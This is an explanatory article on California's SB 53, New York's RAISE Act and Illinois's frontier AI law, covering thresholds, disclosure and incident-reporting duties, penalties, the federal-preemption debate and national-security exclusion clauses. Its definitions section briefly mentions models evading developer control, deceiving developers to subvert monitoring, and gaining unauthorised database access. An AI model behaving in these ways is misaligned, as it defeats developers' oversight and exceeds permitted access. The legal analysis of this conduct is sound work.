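# National-security exceptions and federal-equivalence clauses in state frontier AI laws

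## What the state frontier AI laws require

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, three US states have such laws. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026.

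The three laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents to a state agency. No developer needs a state's approval to release a model. Because the risks covered include biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, some opponents of state regulation argue that the whole subject belongs to the federal government alone.

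### Who has to comply

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and designed for general output across many kinds of task, so the law does not cover a system built for one narrow purpose, however much computation went into it. A company becomes a frontier developer, and takes on the law's duties, as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

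A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its group's revenue is above the threshold. Only large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and report to the state on models they use internally. Smaller ones must still provide a basic transparency report and incident reports. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in March keeps its lighter duties until the following January.

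The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two thresholds, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York further limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

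The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of the danger it poses. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, acknowledges that more efficient training may let developers reach catastrophic capabilities with less computation. SB 53 addresses this only by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The legislature then decides whether to act.

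### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on one definition, which all three states share. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. "Work" here covers developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

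- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than it first looks. A billion-dollar cyberattack would probably fall outside it if a criminal gang closely supervised the model throughout, because the cyberattack part of the definition requires the model to act without meaningful oversight. Many small frauds do not count together as one incident, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

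The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the choice of harms in terms of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what earlier technology already allowed. For example, a search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can pull the information together and guide them through making one, which used to take an expert.

A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report. The California Legislature listed four kinds, and New York and Illinois adopted the list:

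- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

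Only the last of these can happen without harming anyone. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the categories to events that cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such events have helped make frontier AI a policy issue this year, but a developer would have to report a break-in of this sort only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic damage, or involved the model deceiving its developer in the way described above.

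### The main duties

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used in-house could evade oversight. California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters. New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is more demanding but still leaves the substance to the company.

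A developer must comply with whatever framework it has published, but no state sets a level of acceptable risk or a test that a model has to pass. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists the same obligation to implement and comply in Illinois. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the commitments in a framework are legally binding and that breaking them can bring a fine. A developer may still rewrite its framework, and nothing in the text forbids a weaker version, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

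Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when or before they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps they took under their frameworks. Developers can include all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many already publish at release. Illinois also requires large developers' summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

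Release means making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company does not require a transparency report. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such models internally, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The report must give the date of the incident, describe what happened, and explain why it qualifies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also file reports.

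All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, but the amended RAISE Act has no such section. Only Illinois requires an annual audit, and large developers must hire a third party with no financial stake in the company to conduct it. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its framework and published its reports. METR observes that this is a check on procedure and that the auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

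### Where the reports go

In California, developers send reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries. In Illinois, developers similarly report to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, but incident reports also go to the Attorney General.

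New York assigned oversight of large AI developers to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. The law firm Alston & Bird calls this a significant expansion of the department's authority, since it now oversees developers that have nothing to do with finance. The office's powers resemble those of a financial supervisor. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office can add reporting requirements by rule. Illinois copied the disclosure statement and the fee. California has neither, and Cal OES has no comparable general power to make rules.

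### How the laws came about

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and which went much further. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training a model, be able to shut it down, and use outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored where people would use them. He also rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's national-security implications.

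Newsom then commissioned an expert working group. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended public disclosure of developers' safety practices and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 enacted much of this in reduced form. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The frontier developer Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade groups Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the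 law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

New York's legislature passed its own, stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She had already agreed on changes with the sponsors. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The resulting amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. Some differences remain. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), singles out the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from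 California's law.

Illinois used the same template but restored the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require them. California's SB 813, announced in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, creates independent organisations to assess AI systems, but developers don't have to use them.

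### Penalties and dates

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
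| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law, but the penalty sections would not apply to it. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue.

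Illinois sets a later starting date for the framework requirement but not for the transparency report, so in 2027 a large developer will apparently have to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. In practice, the company should already have a framework for California and New York.

Only California's law has been in effect during 2026, so any practical experience with these laws comes from one state and covers less than a full year.

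Four groups of clauses limit developers' duties where those duties touch national security or federal authority. Exclusion clauses leave lawful federal activity out of the definition of catastrophic risk. In California, they also say that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Redaction clauses let a developer remove passages from its published documents to protect national security and certain other interests. Confidentiality clauses exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Federal-equivalence clauses let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal standard the state has designated.

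## The argument that catastrophic AI risk belongs to the federal government alone

These clauses bear on an objection that predates the laws, which is that states are regulating a matter that belongs to the federal government. The developer OpenAI, several of California's own members of Congress and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) all raised it when the state debated SB 1047 in 2024. President Trump's administration has since made a similar case against state AI laws in general. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed over the issue in early December.

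In its strongest form, the argument for exclusive federal authority is that protecting the country from weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks is the job of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Supporters say that judging whether a model makes such an attack easier takes classified knowledge, that publishing the judgment could help an attacker, and that only federal agencies have the specialists to do the testing. Because developers sell the same model across the country, they argue, a California rule also governs people in Ohio, and it may slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. They also argue that the Constitution gives defence and foreign affairs to the national government.

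The argument for leaving catastrophic AI risk to the federal government alone includes four claims, about secrecy, expertise, uniformity and authority. Few opponents of the state laws make all four, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### "Should not" and "may not"

Some people who say that states have no business regulating frontier AI mean that states should leave it to the federal government because federal regulation would work better. A state legislature can weigh that advice and reject it, and Congress can settle the matter by preempting state law. Others mean that the Constitution already forbids states to regulate frontier AI, whether or not Congress acts. A good reply to one argument often doesn't answer the other. For example, a deadlock in Congress may be a reason for a state to act, but it wouldn't make an unconstitutional state law valid.

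The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, mainly makes a policy argument rather than a constitutional one. It says that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". The White House would have little need to ask Congress to take this power from the states if the Constitution already plainly denied it to them.

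Two California Democrats in the House of Representatives, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), also advised that state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts" on the subjects of SB 1047. In the same letter, they recalled fighting to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from preemption, so they were not opposed to state regulation in general.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that AI's threats to national security and economic stability place regulation of frontier models "squarely and exclusively in the authority of the national government" (Frazier, 2025).

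President Trump made both policy and legal arguments in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected that differing state rules make compliance harder and, as a legal matter, that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

### Secrecy

To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard and which details are missing from the open literature. The federal government classifies much of that knowledge, and most state officials have no clearance to see it. A separate worry is that an attacker could learn from a careless risk summary in a transparency report which model to use and what to use it for.

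Both worries are plausible, but critics of state regulation have said little about them. OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 listed defence and intelligence agencies among the bodies better placed to handle weapons risks, but it never mentioned classified information. Executive Order 14365 tells the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, but it contains no argument about secrecy. The First Amendment objection is to compelled speech, and a company could raise it even about harmless information.

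The closest thing to a secrecy objection came from a16z (2024), in a letter to SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener. The firm complained that the bill did not protect confidential material in developers' reports, so "competitors or bad actors" could obtain it through a public records request. The firm was mostly worried about proprietary information, but anyone looking for dangerous information could have made the same request.

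A state can fix exposure more easily than its lack of classified knowledge, because exposure depends on what the law makes developers publish and how well the state guards what it receives. The lack of classified knowledge matters only where state officials have to judge the risk themselves. Under all three laws developers assess the risk, so officials seldom have to do so in routine filing. They could have to in enforcement, since an attorney general who suspected a company of publishing a false statement about its model's usefulness for bioweapons would have to find out what was true.

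### Expertise

OpenAI (2024) made this claim most directly, writing that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are "best managed by the federal government" and naming the National Security Council, the Department of Commerce and the intelligence agencies, among others. It added that states would compete with these agencies for scarce specialists, leaving every government with fewer of them. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), pointed out that leading developers were already working with the federal AI Safety Institute, when the science of measuring AI risks was at an early stage.

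The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year after the SB 1047 letter, OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom that it had committed to working with CAISI to evaluate its models' national-security-related capabilities. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* describes a similar proposal from Andreessen Horowitz for a federal office to study AI security capabilities. Under that proposal, states could still enforce their own laws against harmful uses.

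Bullock (2026), who values the state laws, gives the most careful statement of the claim in *Congress Should Do Something*. He estimates that the federal government has orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity and expertise than the states, and calls it "the only entity that can realistically be entrusted" with very complex, high-stakes national-security projects. His main example is the Illinois audit requirement. The act requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted practice, but it gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. A federal agency with rule-making power could license auditors and set minimum standards.

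Federal capacity is still incomplete, however. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House asked Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, which suggests it did not consider this assured. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock describes a government caught by surprise and relying on powers not designed for AI. An executive order had recently called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber capabilities before release.

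Even if federal agencies are much better at this work, that doesn't mean states should do none of it. Bullock himself concludes that a strong federal framework would do more harm than good if it came with sweeping preemption of state laws. The three state laws also require less expertise than OpenAI assumed in its objection. SB 53, for instance, has no counterpart to SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models. New York's new office is the state body most likely to need specialists.

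Bullock objects to SB 53 partly because it gives California too little authority. He notes that the developer xAI satisfies the law with a bare-bones framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Hiring better experts would not help, because the law sets no minimum quality for these frameworks.

### Uniformity

In Executive Order 14365, Trump said the country is in a race with its adversaries and called state regulation a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* suggests that the Space Race would have been much harder to win under a tangle of state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has long favoured preemption. He supported a 2025 moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted down 99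 to 1, and has since worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

This claim combines two complaints that need different remedies. One is that many states will make conflicting rules, and the other is that a single large state will make a rule for everyone. Fifty identical laws would remove the conflict, but if the other forty-nine states had copied California's law, Californians would still have decided for the whole country.

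Frazier argues that a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from a model trained to meet another's, and that no laboratory can afford fifty training runs. He also argues that state rules on how developers train a model would change the model that everyone gets. He contrasts such rules with a California law on the sale of pork, which the Supreme Court let stand in 2023. In his account, that law did not require out-of-state farmers to change their whole production process or the nature of the product.

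This objection is reasonable against possible future laws but weak against three disclosure laws that share most of their text and do not tell a developer how to train a model. Where the three laws differ, as on the deadline for incident reports, a developer can usually follow the stricter rule. Frazier acknowledged in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* that the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 state AI bills pending in 2025 were narrow and aimed at local concerns.

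The complaint that one state would set the rules for the rest is harder to dismiss, partly because supporters of state laws have accepted its premise. In 2024 Wiener stressed that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about three state frontier bills, observed that state legislators hoped their frameworks might become de facto national standards if Congress did nothing.

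Lofgren and Eshoo added that a state's rule could impose burdens nationwide without protecting the state's own residents. If California restricted the open release of a model, a developer could release it from another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Their objection is stronger against a ban on release than against a disclosure law, because a published safety document is useful wherever people read it.

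Some critics want lighter regulation more than they want uniform regulation. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation" and entrenching the largest companies, in remarks quoted by Project Liberty (2025). His criticism would apply equally to a federal law with the same contents. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and no new federal rule-making body for AI.

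### Authority

Both sides accept that the federal government conducts defence and foreign policy. Lofgren and Eshoo noted that only the federal government can negotiate international agreements on AI, and OpenAI made a similar point about export controls. The state laws involve neither international agreements nor export controls. The two sides disagree over whether a private company's work becomes an exclusively federal matter because it could lead to a national disaster.

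Frazier argues that catastrophic AI risk belongs to the federal government alone because the framers gave the national government the matters on which the country's economic and political stability depends, and left local concerns to the states. He applies this to bioweapons, where he thinks AI has lowered the barriers for attackers faster than defences have improved. In his view, states cannot take over this role even if the federal government fails to act. When state legislators admit to standing in for Congress, he said in the a16z discussion, "you are exceeding the authority of the state". Frazier also cites Mark Rosen, a legal scholar who disagrees with him, for the view that each state can set the limits of its own regulatory powers.

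If the argument holds, it would also apply to much that states already do. They prosecute murder and regulate chemical plants, even though a foreign enemy might be behind a killing or might attack a plant. To exclude states from frontier AI, Frazier needs to explain why the scale of the possible harm changes who may act, but his historical sources concern matters such as trade, currency and war between nations. He would also let states regulate how people use AI locally and impose disclosure duties "in particular contexts", though he reserves the development of frontier models for Congress.

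Most of the other arguments that states may not regulate catastrophic AI risk concern commerce rather than defence. Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the Constitution limits state interference with interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law. In its letter on SB 1047, the firm described the test as whether a law's burdens on that trade exceed its local benefits. If that is the test, a state law that burdened trade lightly enough would pass, so the argument may defeat a particular law but cannot show that states are barred from regulating the subject at all.

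### The reply from sponsors and scholars

California Senator Scott Wiener, a sponsor of state AI legislation, partly accepts the objection. "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this", he wrote in answer to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, but he added that Congress had not done so and that he doubted it would. He also argued that making companies test their models thoroughly would strengthen national security.

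Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren more fully in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades and that California had stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. The state, he argued, had "a duty to use our authority to safeguard the public". He described the dangers as risks to both "national security and public safety", and his reply depends on their being both. An engineered pathogen released in Los Angeles would be an attack on the United States, but it would also kill Californians, and protecting residents from harm is a long-standing responsibility of state government.

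Both sides accept that states have this general power, known as the police power. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal and policy officer at Andreessen Horowitz, said in the discussion with Frazier that states have historically had broad police powers, while the federal government has only the powers listed in the Constitution. The White House would also leave states their "traditional police powers", but only to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. The sponsors think the same power covers a law written specifically for AI developers.

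Scholars of federalism only partly support the states' position. A second article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has preempted state law, it has usually set a substantive federal rule. On that view, the normal alternative to state rules is federal rules rather than no rules. The article also describes an economic theory that assigns each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. The theory seems to favour federal control of catastrophic risk, because a pandemic would not stop at the state line, and people elsewhere would bear much of the harm if a California rule delayed a useful model.

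Many defenders of state action therefore want both the federal and state governments involved. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress should set a minimum standard for national security and existential risks and let states go further. The lawmakers behind the three state laws took a similar position in 2026, when they called on developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in a press release that such an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

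Sponsors of the state laws can answer the claim that states should not regulate catastrophic AI risk by arguing that a state rule may be the best one available if a federal rule would be better but does not exist. To answer the claim that states lack the authority to regulate it, they must also argue that public safety is a state responsibility even when the threat is national.

### What a clause would have to do

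A clause that answers the secrecy claim must let developers leave dangerous details out of published documents and must keep what they send to the state from the public. The law would also have to let companies withhold classified information from the state, because they cannot lawfully give it to a state official who has no clearance.

The expertise claim is an argument for a federal-equivalence clause, which would let a developer rely on a federal agency's test of its model, or on the agency's standard for testing it, without a state official reviewing the matter again. The clause has no effect until a federal agency has run such a test or set such a standard.

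To end conflicts between state rules, compliance with one federal standard would have to satisfy all the main duties in every state. To end the dominance of one large state, the federal standard would also have to apply automatically, because if California decides which federal standards are good enough, it still makes the final decision. Even some opponents of state regulation like the basic approach. R Street's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* welcomed OpenAI's suggestion that states treat federal standards as the baseline for complying with their own rules.

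A state law can include a clause that exempts the federal government's own activities and yields where state and federal duties conflict. That would largely answer the objection that states should not interfere in defence. But no clause can answer Frazier's version of the objection, which is that the Constitution closes the whole field to the states. If he is right, a state cannot gain the power to regulate part of the field by exempting the rest.

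## Federal activities and federal contracts left outside the laws

The exclusion clauses determine whether a developer has any duty under these laws. All three states exclude lawful federal activity, and California adds clauses on federal contracts and preemption.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

Each law excludes from catastrophic risk a foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion matters mainly to the private companies that supply federal agencies with models, since the Constitution already generally stops a state from regulating the agencies directly.

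Suppose a military agency has a frontier model attack an enemy's power grid without human supervision. The damage could exceed $1 billion, and the developer could foresee it. Because of the exclusion, the developer does not have to cover that use in its framework, transparency report, or internal-use summary. If the attack goes as planned, the developer does not have to report the damage as harm from a catastrophic risk.

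The exclusion depends on where the risk comes from, not on who buys the model. A developer that sells the same model to the government and to businesses must still assess whether a criminal could use it against an American power grid. The tests of the model's hacking ability would be much the same for federal and criminal use, so a company with commercial customers gains little from the exclusion. The exclusion covers more when a developer builds a model only for the government, but the developer must still consider whether someone could steal the weights or the model could escape control on the company's own computers.

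Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, where either causes death or injury, are two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, and neither depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. If a military model went out of control during a lawful exercise and injured a soldier, the developer would apparently have to report it.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter repeats the exclusion, so an employee who warned the California Attorney General about the dangers of a lawful military use could not rely on the chapter's protection for reports of catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower statute would not obviously help, because it protects reports of legal violations. An employee in Illinois would have a better fallback, because the Illinois Whistleblower Act also covers a good-faith belief that an employer's activity seriously endangers public health or safety.

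None of the laws names anyone to decide whether a federal activity is lawful. In practice the developer decides first, when it writes its documents or considers whether to report an incident. If the state's Attorney General disagreed and sued, a court would have to rule, perhaps about a secret operation that neither side fully understood. A developer that guessed wrong in good faith might still be liable, because the laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith but contain no similar excuse for failing to file a report.

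It is also unclear whether a company's work for an agency counts as activity "of the federal government". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only what agencies do, so the law still applies to a contractor's own training and testing. A broader reading would also cover whatever the contractor does on the government's instructions. California's separate clause on contracts supports the narrow reading, because the legislature would have had less need for it if the exclusion already covered contractors. New York and Illinois have no such clause, so a contractor there has more reason to argue for the broader reading.

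The exclusion was new in SB 53. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no equivalent in its definition of critical harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then adopted the same wording.

### California's clauses on contracts and preemption

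Section 5(d) lifts SB 53's duties on a frontier developer wherever the act "strictly conflicts" with the terms of the developer's contract with a federal body. Under section 5(e), the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This clause adds little by itself, since the Supremacy Clause would displace a preempted duty anyway.

Both clauses have predecessors in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. The preemption clause is almost word for word the same, but the contract clause is broader in SB 53, where it applies to the whole act. In SB 1047 it applied only to the section containing developers' main safety duties, so a federal contract could not have overridden the bill's whistleblower protections.

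SB 53 also lacks the paragraph that limited the earlier clause in SB 1047. That paragraph would have kept a developer's duties in force for any use outside the federal contract, even if a federal agency had already developed, trained or used the model. Without it, a contract might also affect the public version of a model. For example, an agency might forbid a developer to reveal test results for a base model that the developer also sells commercially. The developer could then argue that section 5(d) excuses it from summarising those results for the public. The words "to the extent" limit this argument but don't defeat it, because they preserve only the duties that don't conflict with the contract.

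Official summaries of the bills offer little evidence of what the legislature intended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), summarizes the bill in 26 points. One covers a routine clause making the bill's duties additional to those in other laws, but none mentions an exception for federal contracts or preemption. The legislature probably added both later that summer. The committee's 34-point summary of SB 53 also omits them. The summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) omits both provisions and the federal-activity exclusion.

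### What New York and Illinois left out

New York adopted neither clause. The exceptions section in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, covers only academic research at accredited colleges and the state's Empire AI research programme. The enacted version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026), is the same. The official list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also matches the amendment, so lawmakers did not add a section on federal contracts or preemption.

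The closing sections of the Illinois General Assembly's act have no counterpart to either clause. One of them bars Illinois cities and counties from passing their own frontier AI rules by making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". The section limits home rule, the power of those cities and counties to govern themselves, not federal authority.

Federal law can preempt the New York and Illinois laws whether or not their texts mention preemption. The lack of a contract clause matters more in practice, because a contract does not automatically have the force of federal law.

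### Example: a model adapted for a defence agency

Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a large frontier developer adapts one of its models for a defence agency. The developer's engineers also use the adapted model internally. The contract bars the developer and its employees from disclosing test results to anyone outside the company and the agency, including state officials. The agency runs the model partly in New York.

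| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Basic facts in the transparency report | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Summary of test results in the transparency report | Lifted | Applies, subject to redaction | Applies, subject to redaction |
| Internal-use summary | Lifted where it would reveal results | Applies | Applies |
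| Incident reports | Apply, except for details that would reveal results | Apply | Apply |
| Ban on false statements | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Ban on contracts that silence employees | Lifted where the contract requires silence | No such duty | Applies |
| Annual audit | No such duty | No such duty | Applies |
| Disclosure statement about ownership | No such duty | Applies | Applies |

In California, the developer must still publish and follow its framework, which describes methods and need not contain test results. Giving the model to the agency for evaluation does not require a transparency report, because the law does not count that as deployment. The developer must publish a report when the agency starts using the model, if the adaptation is a substantial modification. The developer has some influence over whether it qualifies, because its framework must explain how it decides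 which modifications are substantial.

The transparency report must then include facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The contract covers only test results, so it does not conflict with these disclosures, though the developer may redact details to protect national security. The developer never has to summarise results that concern only the agency's lawful use, because they fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. It would normally have to summarise other results, such as a finding that a thief could use the stolen model to make a pathogen, but Section 5(d) lifts that duty because summarising the finding would breach the contract. The developer must still state how far outside evaluators took part, if it can do so without revealing what they found.

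If the model goes out of control and injures someone, the developer still has to report the incident to Cal OES. It can often give a date and a short description without revealing test results. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer has to alert an authority, which could be a federal one because this is a defence project. The developer may stay silent about the secret tests, but it may not publicly state that the adapted model showed no dangerous capabilities if the tests found some.

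New York imposes most of the same duties without the contract exception. The developer can redact its published report where national security requires it, but not the internal-use summary it sends confidentially to the state. If the summary would reveal test results about a catastrophic risk, the developer has to break either the state law or the contract, unless the agency gives permission or a federal law, such as the rules on classified information, overrides the state law. The developer could avoid this conflict by developing the adapted model outside New York, provided the agency also ran it entirely outside the state, because the RAISE Act would then not apply to that model.

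The same conflict arises in Illinois, where the developer must also give an auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, but the act does not let it refuse access. The developer would have to persuade the agency to approve the auditor.

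Illinois also forbids a developer to sign a contract that prevents certain safety employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state. The defence contract does that, so the developer could break Illinois law by signing it. California has almost the same ban, but section 5(d) of its law gives priority to the federal contract.

A developer whose contract conflicts with state law might break the law and accept the penalty, since the $1 million maximum for a first violation could be much less than the contract is worth.

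### How much a contract can excuse

SB 53 does not define "strictly". The word could mean that a developer escapes a duty only if it cannot comply with both the act and the contract. If the contract allowed disclosure with the agency's permission, the developer would have to ask for permission and be refused before it was excused. A looser reading would excuse the developer whenever compliance would breach the contract as written. The stricter reading seems better, because "strictly" should add something to "conflicts". The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include greater transparency.

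Even on the demanding reading, a developer and an agency may be able to contract out of some of SB 53. Section 5(d) does not require the conflicting term to protect national security or the agency to be a defence agency. The developer may propose the term itself and need not tell the state that it is relying on it. SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that sought to waive or obstruct liability for violations, but SB 53 has no such provision. A court might refuse to honour a secrecy term whose only purpose was to avoid the act, though the text gives no clear basis for this.

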